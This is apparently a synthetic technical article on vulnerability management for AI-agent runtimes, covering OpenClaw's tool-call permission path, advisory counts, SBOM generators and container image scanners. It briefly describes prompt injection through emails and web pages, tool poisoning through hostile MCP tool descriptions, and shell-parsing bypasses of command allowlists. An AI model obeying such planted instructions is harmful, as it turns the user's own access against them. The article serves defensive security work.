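# Vulnerability management in AI-agent runtimes: software inventories, image scanning, code analysis and regression tests

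## What an agent runtime is and where its vulnerabilities lie

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on what the model writes. The model produces only text, some of which takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, read or write a file, fetch a web page or use an online service. The agent runtime is the program that reads each request, decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out. It often runs commands inside a container, a group of processes with its own file system and limited access to the rest of the machine. Vulnerability management means finding security flaws in software, repairing them, getting the repairs to users and keeping the same flaws from returning.

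Much of the public evidence on flaws in agent runtimes comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its users' own devices and takes instructions through the messaging apps they already have. The developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, its repository had about 388,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

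*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a local LLM agent as a runtime in the ordinary systems sense: a long-lived process that receives untrusted input and emits privileged actions. The code between input and action includes a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a loader for add-on "skills", a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. The paper argues that earlier safety research studied models, malicious add-ons and the outward behaviour of whole agents, and assumed that this code was correct.

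### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a small programming project's tests. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, which consists of a command tool's name and the command as its argument. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how handlers inside OpenClaw's runtime intercept the call. A parser turns the text into fields that code can work with. The runtime then has a well-formed request, with nothing in it to show whether the user wanted it or a hostile web page steered the model towards it.

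The permission check comes next, and OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes it as a sequence of decisions. A permission mode determines which tools exist, so a read-only session has no tool for editing files. A tool policy then removes tools by name, and a rule that denies a tool always overrides one that allows it. Another setting determines where a command runs. If the policy requires human approval, the runtime ties that approval to the exact command, the working directory and hashes (short fingerprints) of the environment and of the files the command works on. If any of these change before execution, the command does not run. By default, the runtime also refuses the command when no approval screen is reachable.

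The dispatcher passes the permitted call to the code that will perform it. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw handles file reads and web fetches within the runtime process but forwards host commands through a central message broker, the Gateway, to a privileged process on the user's machine. Before executing a command, that process does its own check by comparing the command's text with a list of permitted commands and looking up any stored approval.

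Other calls go to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents over a common protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub's *Under the hood* describes this setup in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents inside automated software workflows. An MCP gateway launches the tool servers from its own container. Only the gateway holds their credentials, which never enter the agent's container. The service buffers the agent's proposed changes to GitHub until the agent exits, then filters them before they take effect.

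A sandboxed OpenClaw command runs in a Docker container, while an unsandboxed one runs in the host's own shell with full access to files and processes. OpenClaw's tool policy allows or denies tools by name, so a session that denies the write tool but allows the command tool is not read-only, because shell commands can also write files. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox as the last barrier to restrict such side effects.

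Finally, OpenClaw can return a command's output within the tool call that started the command. A refusal by the executing machine has its own type, which distinguishes a command that never ran from one that may have run. The output is then added to the text that the model reads before its next step, so the contents of a web page fetched by one call can influence the next call.

### Four layers

The software along this path has four layers, which differ in who writes the code, who announces its flaws and who can fix them.

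Operating-system packages form the base of the container image, the packaged file system from which a container starts. They include the shell, the encryption library and many other components that the runtime's developers never think about. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes a failure in this layer outside the field of AI agents. A forum server's Debian Linux image contained an outdated, faulty library for decoding pictures. The library's developers had already fixed the fault, but nobody had treated the fix as a security patch, and the packaged version on the server lacked it.

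Developers choose third-party libraries and bundle them with their program. Each library may depend on others, so the program tends to include many more libraries than the developers chose. In early 2026 the OpenClaw maintainers moved functions from the core program into plugins, partly to reduce this number. They reason that a tampered package then has fewer ways to reach a user.

The runtime's own code consists of the parser, the permission checks, the dispatcher and the sandbox setup code. Other people usually publish the flaws in the two layers below it, and the runtime's developers have to check the versions they use against those notices. Their own code has no such notices until someone finds and reports a flaw.

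The remaining layer is the host and its configuration, which includes the machine, its open network ports, the folders a container can access, and the places where credentials are stored. Two installations of the same release can differ completely in these respects, so a version number is of little use for assessing this layer. For example, a standard GitHub Actions workflow keeps credentials in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can access. This is convenient for scripts, but GitHub acknowledges that it is dangerous with an agent.

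It is not always clear which layer a vulnerability belongs to. OpenClaw's early sandbox code passed on its Docker settings without checking them, including the list of host folders that the container could reach. This could be seen as a configuration problem or a coding problem. The maintainers treated it as a coding problem and wrote a new module that rejects dangerous settings. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 691 lines added and 6 removed in that fix, and concluded that the isolation had until then come entirely from Docker's defaults.

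### Why an ordinary bug weighs more here

Most of these flaws would be familiar to any programmer. Zhang and colleagues describe, for example, a parser that evaluates an argument from the model as code, a loader that unpacks untrusted data into live objects, and a permission check that runs after the action it should have guarded. Local agents are unusual because every stage of the pipeline runs with the full rights of the user who launched it, including access to the shell, files and stored credentials, and no internal boundary contains a fault in one component. The system can also be vulnerable when each component is sound on its own, since a sandbox gives no protection if the dispatcher resolves a file path outside it.

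An agent is also vulnerable through its input. It reads emails, web pages and documents, any of which can contain instructions that the model then follows. This attack is called prompt injection. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, adopt a common framing with three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to act on outside services. Where all three hold, they argue, prompt injection effectively bypasses authorization. A personal assistant that reads mail and sends replies meets all three in normal use.

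An agent's authority to run commands does not seem to be a vulnerability in itself, since running commands is what the product is for. Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw, complains of reports that treat this authority as a flaw, such as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution). OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent, and people who share an agent share its tool access. A runtime is still vulnerable when it fails to enforce a limit that its developers promise. Steinberger lists several such flaws that the maintainers have fixed, including authentication bugs, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval path.

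### From vulnerability to update

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross a boundary that the software should enforce. An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Many advisories have a CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that lets different databases refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-25253 affects OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 (*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, 2026).

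A Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) class identifies the type of mistake. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder. CWE-863 is incorrect authorization, in which the software checks for permission but gets the check wrong. The entry for CVE-2026-41404 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists the class CWE-863 and links to the project's advisory and the code change that fixed the flaw.

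Severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs up to 10. Zhang and colleagues give the usual bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Li and colleagues report a score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-25253, near the top of the high band.

Usually, someone reports a suspected flaw to the maintainers, who check it, fix it, and publish a new version along with an advisory. Users then install the update. Checking reports can be a heavy burden by itself. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of 109 reports that the reporters had rated critical.

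A commissioned search can produce a much better yield. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarizes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities (2 high, 16 medium and 6 low severity) across 27 private advisories. In one recurring fault, the runtime checked one thing and later acted on another. The maintainers included the fixes in releases 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Users have to install the update themselves, and until they do, their machines remain vulnerable while attackers can read any published advisory.

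### Where the OpenClaw advisories fall

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 73 were filed by 16 February, 150 in the rest of February, and 247 from the start of March. The rate was more than twelve a day in late February and roughly four or five a day before and after. It probably reflects researchers' attention at least as much as the state of the code. The security company AISLE attributes 15 of the first 73 advisories to its own AI system.

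| Where the flaw lies | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway (central message broker) | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command-execution policy | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Over half of the advisories concern the Gateway and the messaging channels, where the runtime has to establish who is talking to it. Separate adapters for Telegram, Nextcloud Talk and other services shared the flaw of recognizing permitted senders by display names or usernames, which people can change. The fixes for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk accept only the permanent account identifier.

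The 77 advisories on the command-execution policy stem largely from the assumption that the runtime can tell what a command will do by analysing its text. The shell has its own rules for line breaks, and programs have their own rules for abbreviated options. Where those rules differed from the parser's, a forbidden command could pass as a permitted one. Developers fixed three such bypasses in separate commits within three days in February. Of the 39 advisories on the container boundary, 2 are critical and 14 are high severity.

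Nearly all the flaws in the table are in the runtime's own code, though those at the container boundary are partly a matter of configuration. This is partly because the table draws on advisories from OpenClaw's repository, which cover only OpenClaw itself. Flaws in a Debian package or a bundled library are normally announced by the maintainers of that component. The table is therefore a poor guide to how many known flaws an OpenClaw image contains.

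### Conventional and agent-specific faults

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) uses complaints instead of advisories. It assigns CWE classes to the security problems described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw, and counts 521 instances in 59 classes. Access failures are the most common (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4%), injection (16.7%) and unsafe execution, mostly through skills, plugins and dependencies (11.7%). The rest are poorly protected secrets (6.7%), network exposure (4.2%), runaway resource use (3.5%) and missing monitoring (3.5%).

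The authors consider secrets, network, resources and monitoring, together about 18%, to be gaps in conventional security hygiene with established remedies. They see access, injection and execution, which make up 64%, as more deeply tied to how agents work, because the model exercises permissions through its choice of tools and untrusted text can reach its context. Data exposure often follows from one of the other failures. All 521 instances still fit an existing CWE class, so "agent-specific" describes the route by which a fault does harm, while the underlying coding mistake is usually an old one.

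The percentages call for caution because Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and 329 of the 521 instances come from Reddit, where people also describe their own misconfigured installations. Access failures are also prominent in a different source. Among the 446 advisories on which Zhang and colleagues tested ClawAudit, their set of code-analysis rules, authorization bypass is the largest class with 77, compared with 31 for path traversal and 30 for command injection.

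Counts of OpenClaw advisories are hard to interpret without a date and a source. The 470 advisories run to 15 April 2026. OpenClaw's own count of 535 published advisories is from 30 April. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 from 31 January to 15 May, then excluded 156 because they lacked a traceable fix or usable source code. Li and colleagues, who relied on public trackers, report only "100+" advisories and "10+" CVEs by April. A tool that looked up flaws solely by the CVE numbers in those trackers would have missed most of the advisories the project had published.

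## Software bills of materials for agent runtimes

To act on an advisory for a bundled library, a runtime's maintainers need to know whether they ship that library and in which version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, so a program can check this. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require publishers who place software on the EU market to produce one.

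### What an SBOM contains

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out seven minimum fields for an SBOM. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) measures real SBOMs against them. Five of the fields describe each component: supplier, name, version, a further unique identifier and dependency relationships. The other two give the SBOM's author and when it was created. Some SBOMs also include licences and a hash of each component. The hash helps to check whether a file on disk is the one the SBOM describes.

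The most useful identifier for finding vulnerabilities is the package URL, a short string that combines a package's source, name and version. For example, `pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3` identifies version 77.0.3 of setuptools from the Python Package Index.

The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Here is part of a CycloneDX file for an invented runtime with an invented library that splits command lines into words:

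```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "pkg:npm/example-argsplit@2.4.1",
      "name": "example-argsplit",
      "version": "2.4.1",
      "purl": "pkg:npm/example-argsplit@2.4.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e...a94f" }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {
      "ref": "pkg:npm/example-runtime@1.8.0",
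      "dependsOn": ["pkg:npm/example-argsplit@2.4.1"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The entry under `components` describes the library, and the one under `dependencies` links it to the runtime that needs it. The hash is shortened to its beginning and end, and the full value would have 64 characters. If someone publishes an advisory for all versions of `example-argsplit` before 2.4.3, a scanner can match it to the library using only the package URL.

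An SPDX file holds much the same information, arranged differently. In version 2.3, libraries appear under `packages`, with each library's version under `versionInfo` and its package URL in a nested list of external references. A separate list of relationships records which packages depend on which. SPDX also has optional sections for single files and code snippets. GitHub's built-in SBOM export uses SPDX.

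### Manifest, lock file or built image

Maintainers rarely write SBOMs by hand. Three common generators are Syft (Anchore), Trivy (Aqua Security) and cdxgen (the CycloneDX project). The components they find depend heavily on the input they scan.

A manifest is the file where developers list the libraries they want. It names only direct dependencies, not the libraries those depend on, and usually gives a range of acceptable versions, such as anything above 1.2.1 and below 1.5.3. An SBOM generator that starts from a manifest has to work out the exact versions and the indirect dependencies, and most do not. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) removed the lock files from more than 3,000 projects, and Syft and Trivy then produced empty SBOMs without any error or warning. A vulnerability scan of an empty SBOM finds nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. For JavaScript,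 cdxgen tried to install the project and then listed what the package manager had chosen, but for Rust it only read the manifest and covered 3.2% of the dependencies.

A lock file is the package manager's record of the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. The generator reads each entry, builds a package URL from the name and version, and copies the links between packages, with little guesswork. But a lock file covers only the libraries of one package manager, so it omits the shell and the encryption library in the container's operating system. It also omits code that developers copied into the project by hand. cdxgen looks for such copies by searching file names for version numbers, and gives these matches a confidence of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for a lock-file entry.

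The third input is the built container image. Syft and Trivy can list the packages in its file system, including those of the operating system. The resulting list comes closest to what users run. It can also include packages that did not come from the lock file, such as those installed by a command in the image's build script.

Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, got different results from the vulnerability scanner Grype depending on its input. A direct scan of a project's directory reported a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of the machine-learning library torch, while a scan of an SBOM that Syft had generated from the same project found nothing. They attribute the difference to the direct scan having covered an installed Python environment. They recommend scanning the SBOM because doing so removed spurious warnings about missing metadata, but it also omitted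 the torch finding, which they say needs separate investigation.

A reader of an SBOM therefore wants to know which input it came from. A 2025 draft from the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a field for this, "generation context", which records whether the SBOM was generated before, during or after the build. Of the three generators, only cdxgen fills it in.

### How complete the lists are

To measure how much these generators miss, Prado and colleagues took JavaScript and Rust projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and used the package manager to write fresh lock files, since the saved ones might be missing or out of date. This left 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Besides the test without lock files, they ran each generator once with only the lock file in the top directory and once with all lock files. They then matched package names that the generators spell differently and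 calculated the share of packages in the lock files that each generator listed. The figures below are averages across projects for the runs with all lock files.

| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft 1.38.2 | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy 0.68.2 | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen 12.0.0 | 98.72% | 99.34% |

The JavaScript gap comes mainly from development dependencies, which developers need to build and test a program but not to run it. The reference set included them, but Syft leaves them out for projects that use npm, the default package manager. In one npm project, it listed all 2,249 production dependencies and none of the 4,930 development dependencies. In projects that use Yarn or pnpm, it listed both kinds in full. Trivy leaves out development dependencies by default but misses some. In the Yarn lock file of a music player, it dropped the development package escodegen but kept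 source-map, which only escodegen needed.

Syft's 43.78% coverage therefore does not mean that it misses more than half of what a JavaScript runtime ships. If the release image contains no development dependencies, a list without them describes it better. But the omitted packages still run on developers' machines and build servers, where attackers have targeted them, so Prado and colleagues recommend separate SBOMs for development and deployment. Syft currently produces one or the other, depending on the package manager.

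cdxgen's coverage has a small gap because it skips certain directories, including any named `examples`, along with the lock files inside them.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, seem to contradict these results, since they found Syft and Trivy 100% accurate on lock files from a collection of 2,414 repositories. They calculated accuracy the same way Prado and colleagues calculated coverage, but used a different reference set of Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP dependencies. It has no JavaScript because their versions of Syft and Trivy returned empty SBOMs for npm's lock file. The studies overlap only in Rust, where Syft reaches 100% in both, while Trivy reaches 100% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 83.85% in Prado and colleagues'. The choice of languages cannot explain that difference, which may come from a change in Trivy between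 the two versions or from differences in the project files available to it.

Both studies use the lock file as the reference, so they mostly test whether a generator can read it. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a more demanding reference for Python and Java. They installed 200 Python projects in clean environments and listed the resulting packages, and they used the build tool Maven to resolve the dependencies of 200 Java projects. In Python, Syft found 34.1% of the packages, Trivy found 32.3%, and Microsoft's SBOM Tool did best with 66.4%. In Java, Microsoft's tool found 98.4%, and no other generator found more than 55%. For 200 JavaScript projects, where the reference was again the lock file, Syft found 40.0% and Trivy 26.5%, close to the figures in the table.

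SBOMs for the same code also vary with the generator and its version. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 C/C++, Java and Python repositories in October 2024 and again a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. Average agreement between generators on which packages were present ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. Newer versions of a generator often gave different results from older ones on the same code. Maintainers who compare the SBOMs of two releases should therefore use the same generator version for both, because a generator upgrade may otherwise look like a change in the runtime.

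### Missing and misleading identifiers

A listed component is of little use if a scanner cannot match it to an advisory. Bhuiyan and colleagues used four tools to generate SBOMs for 10,000 GitHub repositories, 1,000 in each of ten languages, and looked up every package URL in OSV, an open vulnerability database. GitHub's generator gave every component a package URL. Syft did so for roughly 60–90% of components in most languages, while Trivy did so for only 17.7% in C, 27.1% in C++ and 27.3% in PHP. Components without a package URL cannot be looked up this way, so their known flaws do not appear in the results.

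These rates may overstate the problem for some languages. Prado and colleagues found a package URL on every JavaScript and Rust component that Syft and Trivy listed, but Bhuiyan and colleagues found one on only 70.9% of Trivy's Rust components. The first study used CycloneDX output and the second used SPDX, and they may have counted different things as components. Trivy, for instance, also lists the lock file itself.

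A package URL without a version causes the opposite error. OSV returned two vulnerabilities for setuptools 77.0.3, but when no version was given it returned all six setuptools vulnerabilities in its database, and the user cannot tell which ones apply. GitHub's generator leaves out the version when the project's files do not pin one. Only 29.9% of its Python SBOMs and 41.4% of its Java SBOMs had a version for every direct dependency. The generator also omits everything that an unversioned library depends on.

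The identifier can also be wrong when a JavaScript project installs a package under another package's name. One project in Prado and colleagues' collection installed `@hot-loader/react-dom` under the name `react-dom`. Syft listed the real package, but cdxgen and Trivy listed `react-dom`, so a scanner using either of their lists would look up advisories for a package the project did not contain.

A similar problem arises when developers replace a library with their own modified copy, a common way to apply a fix before the library's maintainers publish one. In one such case, cdxgen reported the version as a commit identifier, Syft as a download URL and Trivy as 0.1.3. Only Trivy's value can be compared with a range of affected versions, and even that comparison doesn't account for the developers' changes.

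### Packages that arrive during a run

An SBOM made at release lists the software the runtime shipped with, but an agent that can run commands can install more packages later. If a user asks for a chart, for example, the agent may download a plotting library into its sandbox. If the container exists for a single task, the library is deleted with it. In a long-lived sandbox the library stays, and later tasks can load it even though neither the lock file nor the image's SBOM lists it.

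Radanliev and colleagues propose updating the inventory while the software runs. Their system takes one snapshot when the container starts, another once the program has resolved its dependencies, and a third just before the program writes its output. It then compares the three and merges them into one list. Between snapshots, a monitor records each module the program loads, including any that no package list declared. The system also computes a hash over the SBOM, the script, its configuration and its output, so an auditor can check which software produced a given result.

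They tested the system on fixed data-analysis jobs in R and Python, such as anonymizing records and fitting a regression. It used about 4% of processor time and less than 300 MB of memory. Without the first snapshot's checks, the rate of missed components rose by 14%, and without the monitor, the system missed libraries that loaded late. However, the main comparison was with three tools for reproducing scientific computations, which do not produce SBOMs. The system's higher reproducibility score (98.6%, compared with 87.4% for the best of the three) is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with other ways of keeping an inventory.

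It is also unclear how well the method would work in an agent runtime. The "agentic" components in the title are rule-based monitors, and they watched ordinary scripts. A script loads roughly the same packages each time, whereas an agent may choose different packages on every run or download a program directly from a website. The paper acknowledges that its approach is less suitable for software without a package manager or package URLs.

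*Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines software inventories with records of what ran, and uses them to decide which known vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. It issues its findings in VEX, a machine-readable format for stating whether a vulnerability affects a product. On synthetic agent workloads with 50 to 5,000 components, the system reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92, with up to 42% fewer false positives than version matching alone. Radanliev and colleagues built both the system and the workloads, and they present the results as evidence that the approach is feasible. They make no claim about its accuracy in real deployments.

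### Tool servers, skills and models

A runtime's configuration may name a tool server without specifying an exact version. The package manager then fetches the newest release when the agent starts, so two users of the same runtime can end up with different software. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the usual remedy is to pin the version and add the package to the SBOM. For a server hosted by someone else, the configuration gives only an address, and the operator can replace the software behind it at any time.

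*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that, besides its package, a tool server presents the model with tool names, plain-language descriptions and parameter lists, all of which influence what the agent does. It proposes a "Semantic MCP-BOM" that includes these along with any approval steps. A changed description would then show up even when every library stayed the same. Descriptions can carry hostile instructions to the model, a vulnerability known as tool poisoning. An earlier study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, cited in *@skills* (2026), found it in 5.5% of them.

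Skills are harder to list. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users install one by copying it into a directory that their agent searches, without a package manager, so there is no lock file for a generator to read. The directory also varies, and *@skills* counts 54 different locations within a project across 75 agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plugins can also bundle skills with tool servers and other add-ons.

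*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes an Agent Skill Bill of Materials in the CycloneDX 1.6 format, which existing vulnerability-management software can read. Each entry lists the skill's name, version, declared permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities, plus a hash of its content. The hash is probably the most dependable of these, because it changes when anyone edits the skill, even if they don't update the version number. The declared permissions may not match what the skill actually does.

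An inventory of installed skills does not show which ones an agent used. If a skill turns out to be malicious, its users will want to know which past runs loaded it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a Runtime Skill-BOM, a separate record for each run that lists the skills the runtime offered to the model, activated or excluded. Developers can assemble it afterwards from existing logs if they share identifiers for runs and skills, but collecting and linking the logs takes extra work. Some products already record part of this information. For example, Snowflake's Cortex Agents log the selected skill with its input and result.

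The broadest proposal is the Agent Bill of Materials in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Besides the usual software components, it lists the model, its fine-tuning data, the system prompt, the agent's initial memory and its tool servers. The entry for an open-weight model contains a hash of the weights. Users of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude cannot compute this hash, so the survey suggests a certificate from the provider that ties the model's name to a fixed version of its online service. The survey calls its design a "conceptual specification", and the part for closed models would work only if providers agreed to issue these certificates.

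### Agent inventories from source code

Some tools already generate parts of an agent inventory automatically. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads agents' Python source code. It identifies the agents, prompts, models, tools and memory defined with any of five popular programming frameworks, and maps how they connect. For example, it can find that a research agent may hand a task to a second agent, which can send email only after a person approves.

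In a comparison with three existing generators on 100 projects, AgentFlow completed 98 and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. Trusera's generator produced more entries (3,615), but these were mainly models and software packages and included no agents or tools. Drako's listed 971 components without showing which agent used which, and Cisco's listed 141 components and 22 relationships. These counts do not measure accuracy, since a longer list can simply contain more errors.

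A second experiment gives some idea of how reliable AgentFlow's connections are. It used them to search for places where text in a prompt could influence a dangerous tool. A manual check of 100 of the resulting reports found 73 real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the connection existed, but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end of it. A review of 100 agents that AgentFlow had not reported found 9 risks, which AgentFlow had missed partly because some programs attach their tools only while running.

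AgentFlow covers programs that developers write with these frameworks and explicitly excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. In those products, the user's configuration largely determines which skills and tool servers the agent has, so an inventory built from the source code alone would be incomplete.

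## Scanning container images for known vulnerabilities

An inventory helps to find vulnerabilities only when someone compares it with published advisories. An image scanner lists the packages inside a container image, then looks up each version in vulnerability databases. Trivy both scans images and generates SBOMs, while Grype, Anchore's scanner, gets its package list from Syft. Neither tool runs the software it examines, so a finding means only that a package's version falls within the affected range of some advisory. The program may never use the faulty code. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, 92.0% of the findings were false positives, mainly for this reason.

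### From layers to findings

A container image is a stack of layers. Each layer is an archive of the files that one build step added or changed, with markers for any files it deleted. The scanner unpacks the layers in order and reconstructs the file system that a container would start with. If one layer adds a compiler and a later one deletes it, the compiler still takes up space in the image, but programs in the container cannot reach it and the scanner normally ignores it.

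The scanner then identifies the Linux distribution from a text file and reads the distribution's package database. On Debian, this is a file that lists every installed package with its version and the source package it came from. A source package is the code from which the distribution builds one or more installable packages. For example, Debian builds both the `openssl` command and the `libssl3` library from the source package `openssl`. Debian's advisories refer to source packages, so the scanner has to map each installed package to its source package.

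Libraries from other package managers come with their own metadata. Installing a Python library creates a metadata folder with the library's name and version, and a JavaScript package includes a description file. Unlike C and C++ compilers, the Go compiler writes its own version and a list of the included modules into each program, so a scanner can inspect a Go program without its source code.

For operating-system packages, scanners compare installed versions with the distribution's advisories, using the distribution's rules for ordering versions. For language packages, they use GitHub's advisory database or OSV. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and affected version ranges to CVE records, and scanners use it mostly for the scores and for software the other sources don't cover. Each finding lists the vulnerability's identifier, the package, the installed version,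 the severity and, if there is one, the first fixed version.

### A scan of an invented sandbox image

Suppose a runtime's sandbox image starts from Debian 12, which includes a shell. The build script installs Debian's Python, adds a Python library with the package manager pip and copies in a small Go program that passes results back to the runtime. It then downloads a browser from the vendor's website and unpacks it into a folder. The table lists an invented vulnerability for each component, with invented version numbers.

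| Component | Evidence in the image | Installed | First fixed version | Scan result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell (`bash`) | Debian package database | 5.2.15-2+deb12u1 | 5.2.15-2+deb12u2 | High |
| `python3.11` | Debian package database | 3.11.2-6+deb12u7 | 3.11.2-6+deb12u6 | No finding |
| `example-fetch` | Python metadata folder | 1.4.0 | 1.4.2 | Medium |
| Go standard library in `example-relay` | Build data in the program | 1.25.1 | 1.25.3 | High |
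| Browser in `/opt/browser` | None | 140.0 | 140.2 | No finding |

Each of the three findings needs a different repair. Rebuilding the image with current Debian packages fixes the shell. A developer has to change the version of `example-fetch` in the lock file. The Go program needs recompiling with a newer compiler, but its source code can stay the same.

The scanner reported no findings for either Python or the browser, but only Python is known to be safe. The scanner detected Python's version and correctly identified it as fixed, but it never listed the browser. The browser is probably the worst component to miss because it opens untrusted web pages. Installing it as a Debian package would let the scanner match it against its vulnerability database. Otherwise, the maintainers have to add it to the image's SBOM by hand and follow the vendor's security notices.

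### How version matching goes wrong

Distributions often repair an old version of a program instead of moving to a new one, which is called backporting. In the example, Python's developers might have fixed the flaw in 3.11.9, while Debian might have applied the same fix to 3.11.2 and changed only the suffix after the hyphen of the version number. A scanner that relied on a record listing "all versions before 3.11.9" would then report a vulnerability that Debian had already removed.

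Using the distribution's advisories avoids most of these false alarms, but some can still occur with Python libraries. Debian's packages for these libraries contain the same kind of metadata folder that pip creates. If a scanner treats the folder as a separate pip package, it checks the upstream version number and misses Debian's backported fix. To prevent this, the scanner has to check whether a Debian package owns the folder.

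Static linking causes scanners to miss vulnerabilities because it copies a library's code into the program that uses it, so the library no longer exists as a separate file. If a C program has an older copy of the system's encryption library built in, updating the system library doesn't change that copy. The package database then lists the fixed version while the program still runs the faulty one.

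*SBOMproof* (2025) found that the scanners it compared recognized roughly the same packages in Debian and Alpine images but often flagged very different ones as vulnerable. It attributed the difference to how the scanners handle source and installable packages. Trivy, for instance, relies on its own fields about the upstream source instead of the package URL. A flaw in one source package may therefore appear once in one report and several times in another.

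Vulnerability databases can publish the same flaw at different times and with different severity scores. GitHub's database published a command-injection flaw in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, on 25 March 2026 with a score of 7.6 (OSV, *GHSA-7h8w-hj9j-8rjw*, 2026). The Python community's database followed about 27 hours later with a score of 9.9 (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-106*, 2026). The higher score is based on the assumption that damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and on a rating of high instead of low for harm to integrity and availability. A pipeline that blocks only critical findings would stop the release only if it used the 9.9 score.

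Some fixes never enter a vulnerability database. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a networking library in Debian 12 that still had a flaw with a published CVE. A scanner could report this flaw, but Debian offered no fixed version to install. The library's developers had also fixed another bug with security consequences, but that fix had no CVE, so a scanner had nothing to match.

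### What comparisons of scanners show

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 images from Docker Hub, a large public image registry. They chose images with many downloads, including downloads of other images built on them. The scans produced 80.7 million distinct findings, counting each combination of vulnerability and package within an image once. Only 2.7% of these were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by just one. The scanner with the highest coverage reported 66.9% of the findings.

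Trivy's failures explain a little of the disagreement among the scanners. It ran without error on 79.9% of images, compared with 96.4% for Grype and 94.6% for OSV-Scanner. Four in five of its error messages concerned a lock on its local cache, which several scans were trying to use at once. Three-way agreement was presumably impossible on the affected images, but if they resembled the others, complete runs would have raised the agreement rate from 2.7% to only a little over 3%. The failures also matter in practice, because a pipeline that treats a failed scan as a clean one will approve an unexamined image.

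More of the disagreement comes from OSV-Scanner. Trivy and Grype shared 22.2 million findings, but based on the published figures, OSV-Scanner appears to have shared fewer than 7 million with the other two combined. OSV uses its own identifiers for many distribution flaws, so some of the gap may come from the scanners reporting the same flaws under different names.

*Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compared seven scanners on a much smaller set of images, using the Jaccard index. For two scanners with sets of findings *A* and *B*, the index is the number of findings in both sets divided by the number in either:

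J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

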